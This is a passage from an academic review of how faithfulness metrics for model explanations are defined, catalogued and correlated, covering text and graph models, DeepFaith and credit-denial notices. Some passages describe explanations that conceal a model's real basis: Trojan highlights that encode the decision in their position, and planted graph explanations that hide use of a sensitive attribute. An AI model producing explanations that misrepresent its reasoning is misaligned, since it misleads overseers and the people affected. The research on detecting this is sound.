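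Masking raises this problem in practice. Sufficiency with grey filling and sufficiency with blurred filling have different formulas, but an evaluator might see both as attempts to measure how the model responds when the information in a region is removed. Shanklin and colleagues concede that the replacement value may belong to the specification or to the measuring procedure, depending on the setting. If so, distinguishing the two cases requires a criterion other than exact reconstruction.

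Their other argument is stronger and does not rely on the reconstructions. An explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution does so on its own. A rationale may mean that the prediction depends on the named features or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution may be read as a prediction of the effect of changing each feature, a ranking of the features, or a list of the top few. In the last section's model, either of two features, a and b, supplies most of the score, so it is true that a is enough for most of the score but false that the score depends on a. More precise measurement would not make these two results agree, because both are already correct.

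We can turn this into a rough test. Two procedures are indicators of the same target if someone can state what both are meant to measure and describe how each misses it. Grey filling and blurring pass, since grey filling may add an artificial edge and blurring may leave information behind. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness fail, since neither is an attempt to estimate the other, and "accuracy about the model" is too vague to be their shared target until someone says what the explanation asserts. The test supports Shanklin and colleagues on the differences between their groups. Many differences within a group, including much of the variation due to masking value, could still be measurement error.

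Some researchers do treat disagreement as error. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares a gold-standard explanation of a graph with an adversarial one that contains none of the information that determines the label. One standard metric scores the two about equally, and two others rate the adversarial explanation as better. The paper attributes this to altered inputs that are unlike the training data, and its revised metrics correctly rate the gold-standard explanation as better. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, also propose a test that takes the data distribution into account, and they report that its judgements differ significantly from those of earlier methods and are more reliable. Calling one judgement more reliable than another assumes that both are meant to measure the same property. That assumption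 is reasonable for two versions of one metric, and a better choice of altered inputs might well bring their results closer, but it would not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree about feature a.

### What a highlight claims

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They studied language models in which a selector highlights part of a text and a predictor sees only the highlighted words. Researchers usually call these highlights faithful by construction, because they are provably the predictor's only input.

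Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways such a highlight can still mislead. In the first, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selector makes the decision itself and encodes it in the position of the highlight. For example, it could highlight the beginning of the text for a positive review and the end for a negative one, and the predictor would then decode the answer from the position rather than the words. In the second, the selector reaches its decision from one part of the text and passes on a different part, chosen to lead the predictor to the same answer. Their example is a film review with the words "Iran" and "disappointed". A selector could decide from "Iran" and highlight "disappointed", and a reader would have no reason to suspect that "Iran" had determined the answer.

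To test whether Trojans are possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions of three existing models from the highlight pattern alone. They were right 52% to 63% of the time on a film-review dataset, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 35% to 42% of the time on a news dataset, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The patterns therefore carry information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors use it. For example, the verdict might tend to appear in a particular place in positive reviews.

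Jacovi and Goldberg attribute these failures to the lack of a definition of what a highlight is supposed to mean, and they list eight possible claims. These include that the highlighted text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, that it contains *all* the information behind the decision, and that the model selected it before, or after, deciding. The claims combine into two main readings. Under the summary reading, the model condenses the text first and decides from the condensed version. Under the evidence reading, it decides first and then points to supporting text. They argue that the two-component models guarantee neither reading.

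They propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then looks for a highlight that leads the predictor to the same decision. This guarantees the evidence reading, though the highlight may omit other evidence that the predictor used. More generally, they want an explanation to be both causally accurate and aligned with what people take it to mean. They distinguish alignment from plausibility because a user can correctly understand an explanation of a model and still find the model's reasoning absurd.

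This supports the argument that the same explanation can make several claims, but it also shows a limit of the functional. Several of the eight claims concern the order in which the model selects and decides. This order is part of the model's internal computation, so metrics that use only output scores may not detect it. A Trojan highlight gets a perfect sufficiency score if the evaluator runs the predictor on the highlighted text, because the predictor never had any other input. Anyone who still calls the highlight unfaithful is using a different standard of accuracy from the one the functional's eight metrics share. Rival concepts are therefore harder to rule out for faithfulness in general than for those eight metrics.

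### One template for graph networks

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify graphs (nodes joined by edges), such as molecules. An explanation is a subgraph that is supposed to contain all and only the relevant parts. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the subgraph affects the output. Metrics used in practice weaken these definitions by testing only some changes and averaging the effects.

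Seven existing metrics, four of sufficiency and three of necessity, fit one template with two parameters: how the evaluator measures a change in output and which changes to the graph are tried. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the metrics are still not interchangeable. For some models and graphs, replacing one distribution of changes with another can change an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other. The proof shows that such extreme cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

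Their experimental example is less convincing. They scored the sufficiency of explanations from three graph networks with two procedures. One only deleted edges, and the other could also swap in the rest of another graph. On ordinary test graphs, the network called LECI scored 82 to GSAT's 84 when edges were only deleted, and 81 to GSAT's 78 when swaps were allowed. The top two networks also changed places on graphs from a different distribution. But all of these gaps are 2 or 3 points, and in each comparison at least one of the two networks varied by about that much or more across five random seeds, so the reversals could be due to chance.

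Their result about necessity is more informative. Consider a line of nodes u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ and a one-layer network, in which only u₂ can affect the prediction for u₁. A good explanation includes only the edge between u₁ and u₂, while a padded one includes every edge in the line. Some necessity metrics delete the entire explanation, which cuts u₁ off from all other nodes in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. Another metric deletes each included edge with a fixed probability. It also fails to penalize padding, because the chance of deleting the one edge that matters does not depend on how many others the explanation includes.

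Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the edges an explanation names instead. If the evaluator deletes one of these edges at random, the important edge is always deleted when it is the only one named, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being deleted when the explanation also names nine irrelevant edges. When they enlarged one network's explanations from the top 30% to the top 90% of edges, the existing metric rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

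Whether the old metrics are defective depends on what the explanation is taken to mean. If it means that the prediction depends on *something* in the subgraph, the padded explanation is true and its score should not drop. If it means that every named edge matters, the padded explanation is false, and a metric that ignores padding tests it poorly. Azzolin and colleagues adopt the second reading when they define a faithful explanation as one containing all and only the relevant elements. An evaluator therefore has to specify what an explanation means before judging which of a metric's results are errors.

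They then combine sufficiency and necessity into one faithfulness score using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. An explanation that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give both explanations 0.5. This use of "faithfulness" is formative, meaning that the components define the property. Using the harmonic mean implies that strength on one component should not make up for weakness on the other.

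Researchers must also choose how strictly the claim must hold. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for graph networks that always distinguish between different inputs, a perfectly faithful explanation is completely uninformative. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier warned that an all-or-nothing notion of faithfulness may set an unrealistic standard, and called for a graded one. Researchers using a graded notion would still have to decide which departures from perfect faithfulness matter most.

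*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the case for a shared requirement. It shows that graph networks that produce their own explanations can reach the best possible accuracy while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and they also arise naturally. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect them. It is hard to think of a reasonable specification of faithfulness that these explanations would meet, so a metric that passes them cannot always be defended on the grounds that it uses a different specification.

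### DeepFaith and the shared optimum

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) come closest to claiming that the metrics have a single target. In *DeepFaith*, which presents a neural network trained to explain another model, they express ten metrics in common notation and argue that one ideal explanation would get the best possible result on all of them. Four of the metrics compare importance scores with changes in the output, and six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order in which the scores rank the features.

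Guo and colleagues consider an attribution that would achieve the highest possible correlation between its summed importance scores and the changes in output, for *every* input and *every* collection of feature sets that an evaluator might mask. Such an attribution would be optimal on the four score-based metrics by definition. They prove that its ranking of the features would also be optimal on the six order-based metrics.

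Such an attribution does not always exist, and the last section's four-feature model has none. Masking c lowers the score by 0.4 and masking a does not lower it at all, so c must have a higher importance than a. By the same reasoning, d must have a higher importance than b, so the total importance of c and d must be higher than that of a and b. But masking a and b together lowers the score by 0.6, while masking c and d together lowers it by 0.4, so the total for a and b must also be higher than the total for c and d, which is a contradiction.

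The supposition does hold when each feature adds a fixed, non-negative amount to the score regardless of the others. The metrics therefore share an ideal in such models, but the theorem shows that they can have different ideals when features interact.

Even a shared ideal does not make metrics agree about explanations that fall short of it. Take a constructed model that adds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three features, and remove one feature at a time to compute infidelity and correlation:

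| Attribution | Average score over three deletions (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubled: 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.127 | 1 |
| Swapped: 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.79 |

The exact attribution is best or joint best on all three. The doubled attribution scores better than the swapped one on deletion because its order is right, but the swapped one scores better on infidelity because its amounts are closer to the exact ones. Real explanations are nearly always imperfect, so evaluators have to make comparisons like this one.

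To fit infidelity into their framework, Guo and colleagues replace its squared error with a correlation, which ignores the overall scale of the attribution. As the table also shows, the doubled attribution then becomes ideal, and part of the disagreement disappears because the metric has changed. This substitution would break Shanklin and colleagues' rule that a rewritten metric must preserve the original's rankings.

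To train DeepFaith, Guo and colleagues collect explanations from existing methods, discard those that do badly on any of the ten metrics, and train the network to reproduce the rest. They then gradually shift the training towards maximising the correlation in the theorem. Across twelve tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith has the best average rank over the ten metrics, though it ties with other methods on two tasks. Its average ranks range from 1.8 to 4.4, whereas a method that came first on every metric would average 1.0.

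On one image task, it scores 0.884 on monotonicity correlation but only 0.026 on faithfulness correlation. On a health dataset, its faithfulness correlation is 0.788. Imperfect training may explain part of this. Still, the near-zero result provides no evidence that any attribution for the image model has high correlations for all feature sets. A method could also do well on average across ten metrics even if each metric measured a different property.

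### Reasons for a credit denial

If faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, the setting in which people use an explanation might complete it. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

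Shanklin and colleagues examine a method by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant on the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that is higher for riskier applicants. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

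The choice of reference can change the notice. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each percentage point of available credit used and subtracts 0.2 for each year of credit history. The applicant uses 60% of available credit and has 4 years of history.

| Reference applicant | Share due to credit use | Share due to short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 30% use, 8 years | 1.5 | 0.8 | credit use |
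| Very strong: 10% use, 25 years | 2.5 | 4.2 | short history |

Both notices are accurate about the same model and applicant, but one compares the applicant with someone who barely qualified and the other with an excellent borrower.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the approval standard. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. It is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and they need only reach the standard. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable.

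This is a good argument for using a reference near the pass mark, but it depends more on the purpose of the notice than on the rules. The other example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants, so a lender could follow the guidance without using a nearby reference.

How to divide joint effects is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) independently adds 3, and inquiries (recent applications for credit) add 2.5. The total difference from the reference applicant is 9.5.

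The Shapley values split the joint effect equally, as they did for features c and d in the last section, so history and utilisation get 2 each.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting the utilisation figure alone would get the applicant approved, but correcting only delinquency or only inquiries would not. If the lender has the wrong utilisation figure on file, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

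Naming the factors with the largest individual effects has its own drawback. The individual effects add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect of 4 twice. A notice that names history and utilisation suggests two problems worth 4 each, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4 in total. If we instead ask which *pair* of corrections would help most, we get another answer:

| Two reasons named | Total Shapley share | Sum of individual falls | Fall if both are corrected |
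|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| History and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Each column favours a different notice. (Utilisation and delinquency get the same figures as history and delinquency.)

Individual corrections do not always work either. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if *either* history or utilisation was poor. Correcting just one would leave the penalty in place, even though correcting both would remove it. The individual effects would therefore be zero, and neither factor would appear on the notice. Shapley values would still assign 2 to each.

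The law requires reasons that the model actually used, but it does not say how to rank factors that act together. One purpose of these notices is to help applicants. That counts against the Shapley notice in the first case, because it hides the most useful single corrections, but it does not supply a rule that works in both cases. Another purpose is to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to state the real basis of their decisions, which doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect either. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, along with the justification of the assessment rule and the aggregation.

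The setting thus narrows the specification but leaves the lender some discretion, which the lender could use to choose a test that makes its explanations look more faithful. Azzolin and colleagues raise this risk for loan decisions. They argue that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing how the evaluator measured changes in output and which input changes were tried, and that banks certifying their own explanations should not be allowed to withhold these details.

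## Catalogues of explanation properties and where they place faithfulness

Evaluators need terms for stating what a faithfulness score tests. Several research groups have tried to supply them by reading hundreds of papers and cataloguing the properties that a good explanation should have. The catalogues disagree about what faithfulness includes. Some divide it into parts and others treat it as one property, and different catalogues can list the same metric under different properties.

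### The Co-12 list

The Co-12 is a list of twelve properties of explanations whose names all begin with "co". Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew it from earlier conceptual writing on explanation quality. They tried to cover as many of the proposed properties as possible, grouped different terms for similar ideas and kept overlap low.

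They then used the list to classify how researchers evaluate explanations in practice. They searched twelve major conferences for papers from 2014 to 2020 whose titles contained a word starting with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search found 606 papers, and they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a model.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
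| Content | Correctness | how faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | how well the explanation distinguishes this output from other possible ones |
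| Content | Covariate complexity | how complex the features in the explanation and their interactions are |
| Presentation | Compactness | how large the explanation is |
| Presentation | Composition | how the explanation is formatted and organised |
| Presentation | Confidence | whether the explanation includes probabilities, and how accurate they are |
| User | Context | how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs |
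| User | Coherence | how well the explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| User | Controllability | how far the user can influence the explanation |

Nauta and colleagues equate correctness with faithfulness and coherence with plausibility, and they want evaluators to test correctness and coherence separately. They describe correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth", and they divide completeness into reasoning-completeness and output-completeness. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's inner workings the explanation describes. A model simple enough for people to read directly is fully reasoning-complete, while a surrogate (a simpler model trained only to copy another model's outputs) is at the opposite extreme. Output-completeness is how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output. A heatmap that highlights one relevant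 pixel may be correct but is probably not output-complete, while one that highlights the entire image is output-complete but probably wrong about the importance of individual pixels.

Faithfulness in the broad sense includes correctness and both kinds of completeness, since an explanation that omits most of what drove an output represents the model badly. Nauta and colleagues use "faithfulness" only for correctness. They classify the sufficiency test under output-completeness, so by their labels it does not measure faithfulness, although DeYoung and colleagues proposed it for that purpose.

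### Properties at the border

Consistency, continuity and contrastivity are harder to classify because each describes how explanations vary across runs, inputs, models or outputs, and how they *should* vary depends on the model.

Consistency partly means that an explanation method should give the same result each time. But a method can be inconsistent without being wrong. In the earlier four-feature model, either a or b is enough for a score of 0.6 out of 1.0. A method that returns a on one run and b on the next would be right both times if its explanation means only that the returned feature is enough for most of the score.

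Nauta and colleagues also include implementation invariance under consistency for methods that observe only inputs and outputs. Implementation invariance requires two models with the same outputs for all inputs to get the same explanations. This is a condition of faithfulness if a faithful explanation represents a model's behaviour, but two such models may need different explanations if it represents the model's computation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) takes the computational view and leaves agreement across models out of its definition of consistency.

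Continuity is evidence about faithfulness only when the evaluator also knows how smoothly the model behaves. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that an explanation's sensitivity to small input changes depends partly on the curvature of the model's function, but that some explanations change faster than the function does. An abrupt change in the explanation is therefore suspicious where the model is smooth, but may be accurate where the model also changes abruptly.

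The catalogues disagree most about where to place contrastivity. One way to test it is to check that the explanations for two possible outputs, such as "car" and "dog", differ. Nauta and colleagues count this as a test of the explanation's content, but Dembinsky and colleagues place it under plausibility, because people expect different outputs to have different reasons. Either way, it is not a reliable test of faithfulness. If a lender's model approves or refuses applicants based on a single score, the same features drive both decisions, and an accurate heatmap may highlight the same features for both.

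Another contrastivity test in the Co-12 is the data randomisation check. The evaluator trains a second model on shuffled labels and checks that its explanations differ from the original model's. Nauta and colleagues credit this check to the same paper as the parameter randomisation check, in which the evaluator scrambles the model's parameters and checks that the explanation changes. Both test whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned, but Nauta and colleagues classify the parameter check under correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues put both under fidelity, their name for faithfulness.

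### One procedure for several properties, several procedures for one

Nauta and colleagues sort the automated tests in their papers into 29 methods and mark which properties each can measure. Ten of the 29 have more than one mark. Incremental deletion, which produces the deletion curve, has three:

- **Correctness:** whether removing the highest-ranked features lowers the model's score faster than removing features at random.
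- **Output-completeness:** whether the model's decision changes once all the features the explanation treats as important are gone.
- **Compactness:** how many features have to go before the decision changes.

All three results come from one curve. An attribution whose curve drops steeply at the start tends to do well on all of them, so they are likely to correlate even if the three properties are unrelated. An evaluator who reported the three results as separate evidence would be counting much of the same evidence three times.

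Nauta and colleagues also list seven methods that can measure a single property, correctness, and these differ greatly in how much they establish. In the white box check, the evaluator explains a model whose reasoning is known and compares the explanation with that reasoning. The parameter randomisation check, which tests whether explanations change when the model's parameters are randomised, is much weaker. Nauta and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a method could pick features arbitrarily, using the model's parameters only to seed a random number generator. It would pass because its explanations would change with the parameters, even though they would give no information about the model's reasoning.

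Output-completeness has two tests that can contradict each other. In the preservation check, the evaluator keeps only the explanation's features, and the model's decision should stay the same. In the deletion check, the evaluator removes them all, and the decision should change. These are the procedures behind sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with a decision in place of a score. Suppose the four-feature model decides "yes" whenever its score is at least 0.5:

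| Features named | Score with only those kept | Preservation check | Score with those removed | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | pass | 1.0 | fail |
| a and b | 0.6 | pass | 0.4 | pass |
| c and d | 0.4 | fail | 0.6 | fail |
| all four | 1.0 | pass | 0 | pass |

The explanation that names only *a* passes the preservation check for output-completeness but fails the deletion check. The preservation check fails when an explanation leaves out something the decision needs, and the deletion check fails when it leaves out a substitute, here *b*. Naming extra features doesn't make either check fail, so an explanation that names all four features passes both.

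The boundary between correctness and output-completeness does not match Shanklin and colleagues' division between dependence and retained support, because Nauta and colleagues put both a test of dependence and a test of retained support under output-completeness. They also separate the deletion check from incremental deletion, which they treat mainly as a test of correctness, although they note that the deletion check is a single point on the incremental deletion curve.

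Their argument about surrogates also applies to deletion tests. They use "fidelity" for the agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's, and insist that it does not measure correctness, because a surrogate can produce the same outputs by a different process. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, someone can construct another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Deletion tests also observe only the model's outputs, so if matching outputs cannot establish correctness, a deletion curve cannot either. Deletion tests do run the model on altered inputs, but an evaluator can also compare a surrogate with the model on altered inputs.

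Infidelity can be classified under either correctness or output-completeness. It can be seen as a perturbation test of importance scores, which Nauta and colleagues would file under correctness. But because it uses the attribution to predict changes in output, it can also be seen as a test of a very simple surrogate, which they would file under output-completeness. They mention mean squared error as one way to report surrogate fidelity.

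### Seven properties, four properties and six categories

Dembinsky and colleagues compiled VXAI, the catalogue behind the DFKI website mentioned earlier. They reviewed 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They then sorted the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups by procedure and aim.

They then assigned the groups to seven properties. Parsimony (being concise) and plausibility concern how well people can understand the explanation. The other five are technical: coverage (whether every output gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. More groups test fidelity than any other property, 18 directly and 3 in part.

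Fidelity in VXAI combines correctness and completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that an explanation could be correct but incomplete, or complete but padded with irrelevant features. They merge the two properties because either fault misrepresents the model, and because they think the properties are too closely interwoven in practice to evaluate separately. The first reason doesn't justify merging them, since two different faults can both misrepresent a model. The second conflicts with their own account of deletion, where they write that removing the most relevant features first tests correctness and removing the least relevant first tests completeness.

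Merging similar procedures can also hide an important difference. The largest of the 41 groups, with 119 source papers, compares explanations with an answer assumed to be correct. Some of these papers use synthetic data designed so that an accurate model must rely on certain features, while others use human annotations of what should matter. Dembinsky and colleagues classify the whole group under both fidelity and plausibility, although they warn that human annotations tend to reflect plausibility. Nauta and colleagues separate the two kinds of comparison and state that agreement with human expectations measures only coherence.

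Subhash and colleagues compared mathematical definitions instead of names. Starting with papers from two machine-learning conferences over five years, they found that nearly all the formulas fell under four properties: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. They present this as a reduction of the Co-12 from twelve properties to four, but homogeneity is new. It concerns whether explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs, such as demographic groups. Nauta and colleagues had left fairness out of their review.

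Subhash and colleagues treat faithfulness as one property but distinguish two errors within it. A false positive is an unimportant feature that the explanation lists as important, and a false negative is an important feature that it leaves out. They think avoiding false positives is important when a loan applicant or a heart patient is deciding what to change, since acting on a listed feature should change the output. A scientist looking for new protein interactions may prefer some false positives, which expert knowledge can weed out, to a false negative that hides a discovery.

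This distinction matches "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth" better than many of the Co-12 tests do. It also gives a practical reason to separate the two. A single faithfulness score could rate an explanation that lists two irrelevant features the same as one that omits two relevant features, even though the applicant and the scientist should choose differently. But counting errors requires deciding what makes a feature important. In the four-feature model, feature a is a false positive if "important" means that removing a feature changes the model's score, but a true positive if it means that the feature is enough to produce most of that score.

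Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, sorts its metrics into six categories, which Dembinsky and colleagues describe. Three of these, faithfulness, robustness and complexity, are properties of explanations. The other three group metrics by how they work. Localisation metrics compare the highlighted area with where people expect it to be, randomisation metrics randomise something, and axiomatic metrics test a formal condition. This is a convenient way to organise software, but it mixes properties with procedures. For example, the parameter randomisation check is grouped by its procedure in Quantus, but it is a test of correctness in the Co-12 and of fidelity in VXAI.

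Many reviews that cover explanation metrics do not classify them by property. Dembinsky and colleagues compared 30 earlier reviews and recorded no classifying properties for 14 of them. A reader of such a review can learn how to compute a score without learning what it is supposed to measure.

### Deletion, sufficiency and infidelity under different labels

The table shows how each of the four catalogues labels the main metrics. Bold type marks labels that change or are uncertain. "Inferred" means the catalogue doesn't explicitly list the metric, so the label is based on how the catalogue defines its categories.

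| Metric | Co-12 | VXAI | Subhash and colleagues | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve, most important first | correctness; also output-completeness and compactness | fidelity, as a test of correctness | faithfulness (inferred) | faithfulness (inferred) |
| Comprehensiveness | **output-completeness** | fidelity, as a test of **correctness** | faithfulness (inferred) | faithfulness (inferred) |
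| Sufficiency | output-completeness | fidelity, as a test of completeness | faithfulness (inferred) | faithfulness (inferred) |
| Infidelity | **correctness or output-completeness** (inferred) | fidelity | faithfulness (inferred) | faithfulness (inferred) |

Comprehensiveness falls under different properties in different catalogues. Nauta and colleagues treat removing the whole explanation as a test of whether it covers everything that matters. Dembinsky and colleagues treat removing the most relevant features as a test of whether those features are necessary, which they equate with correctness. Both readings are reasonable. If the model's score stays high after the removal, that result alone cannot show whether the named features are unimportant or are important but have substitutes that the explanation omitted.

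Metric names are also used inconsistently. VXAI gives the name "sufficiency" to a group of tests for explanations that use high-level concepts. In one of these tests, the evaluator finds all the inputs with the same explanation and counts how many get the same prediction. This test involves no masking, unlike DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency, which VXAI places in a separate group with the deletion curve.

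"Completeness" also has a meaning unrelated to omitted features. Some of the tests that VXAI groups with infidelity check whether the importance scores add up to the total change in the model's output, and one of them is called completeness. In the four-feature model, an attribution of 1.0 to a and 0 to b, c and d passes these tests, even though b, c and d can also affect the score.

### What the catalogues can establish

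The catalogues bear mainly on content validity, which is how fully a measure covers what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test without division questions lacks content validity, and anyone can see this just by reading the questions. Similarly, an evaluator who uses only the preservation check can see from the Co-12 that this check would miss an explanation padded with irrelevant features. Nauta and colleagues found gaps of this kind in practice. Of the papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence. Another 73 papers quantitatively evaluated exactly one property, often coherence, so favourable results in those papers may not be evidence of faithfulness.

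Content validity depends on the judgement of whoever compiled the list, and there is little evidence about how reliable that judgement is. Nauta and colleagues had two reviewers independently decide whether to include each of 81 papers, many of them chosen because the initial reviewer was unsure. The reviewers agreed on 68, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.625. This measures agreement only about which papers were relevant. To support their decisions about which property each method tests, Nauta and colleagues report only discussion within the team and an extra check by the first author. VXAI treats comprehensiveness, data randomisation and contrastivity differently from Nauta and colleagues, which suggests that agreement on the properties might be lower, although some of the differences arise because the two teams define the properties differently.

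The search terms also affect what a catalogue covers. Nauta and colleagues do not cite DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, which appeared at one of the twelve conferences but has none of their search terms in its title. They still included its two procedures because other papers used them. They could more easily have missed a property that researchers discussed only under unusual names.

Even a perfect catalogue would record only the distinctions that researchers draw, and could not show that scores for one property vary independently of scores for another. Subhash and colleagues reduced the twelve properties of the Co-12 to four, and Dembinsky and colleagues later settled on seven. These numbers differ because the compilers chose different definitions and scopes, not because anyone had measured explanations and found that many properties. Dembinsky and colleagues did no empirical benchmarking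 and left the question of when the metrics agree or conflict to future work. Their claim that correctness and completeness cannot be disentangled is therefore a hypothesis, as is Nauta and colleagues' distinction between the two.

There is still a good case for reporting faithfulness as several separate properties. Different errors harm different users, and the four-feature model shows that two tests can disagree without either being inaccurate. A reader can also average separate results for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but cannot recover them from a single fidelity score. Separate labels for correctness and coherence make it harder to present a plausible explanation as a faithful one.

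One argument against dividing explanation quality into many properties is that naming a procedure can make it look like a property. If an evaluator reports correctness, output-completeness and compactness from one deletion curve, the results appear to describe three aspects of the explanation but may mostly reflect one masking value. A long list also makes it easier for developers to report only the properties on which their method does well, and it leaves fewer tests for each property. Nauta and colleagues found only one automated method each for consistency, confidence and controllability. With a single method, nobody can check whether different measures of the property agree, and a low correlation with the other properties could come entirely from that method.

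## Correlation studies of faithfulness metrics

Several groups have tested whether faithfulness metrics agree by computing them on the same explanations and correlating the scores. They mostly report low correlations and suggest that the metrics measure different things. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because their size and even their sign depend on what the researchers correlate across, which explanations they include and how noisy each metric is.

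### Removal order and masking on small photographs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. They used sensitivity analysis (the size of the model's derivative), gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition, and a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. As a control, they added an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the model.

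They scored the heatmaps on three metrics. Two were versions of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), in which they masked up to 100 single pixels in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant. A large area is good when the most relevant pixels are masked first and bad when the least relevant are. The third metric, which they call faithfulness or F, is Sensitivity-n with n = 1, which they estimated from 100 randomly chosen pixels. They masked pixels with either the average colour of the dataset or random colours.

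The table gives their Spearman rank correlations across the test images, with signs flipped where needed so that a positive number means agreement. Masking uses the average colour unless stated otherwise.

| Metrics compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| F and AOPC, least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
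| AOPC in the two orders | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| AOPC, most relevant first: average and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The two masking colours give fairly similar scores, F is only weakly related to AOPC, and the two orders of AOPC conflict for every method.

The methods' average rankings also conflicted. When the most relevant pixels were masked first, gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour as the mask, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest with both types of mask, and gradient × input ranked lowest. An edge detector doesn't use the model, so a metric that ranks it near the top must be measuring something other than faithfulness.

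Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. The first is that edge-like heatmaps give low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing such a block with the average colour removes little that the classifier uses. The second is negative importance, which gradient × input and SHAP assign to pixels that count against the predicted class. The least-relevant-first order removes the most negative pixels first, and both methods did worse than a random order. The network already gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise the score. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), evaluators usually order features by magnitude, ignoring sign. That would put strongly negative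 pixels last in the least-relevant-first order, so the conflict may partly come from how Tomsett and colleagues defined "least relevant".

### Differences between images and differences between explanations

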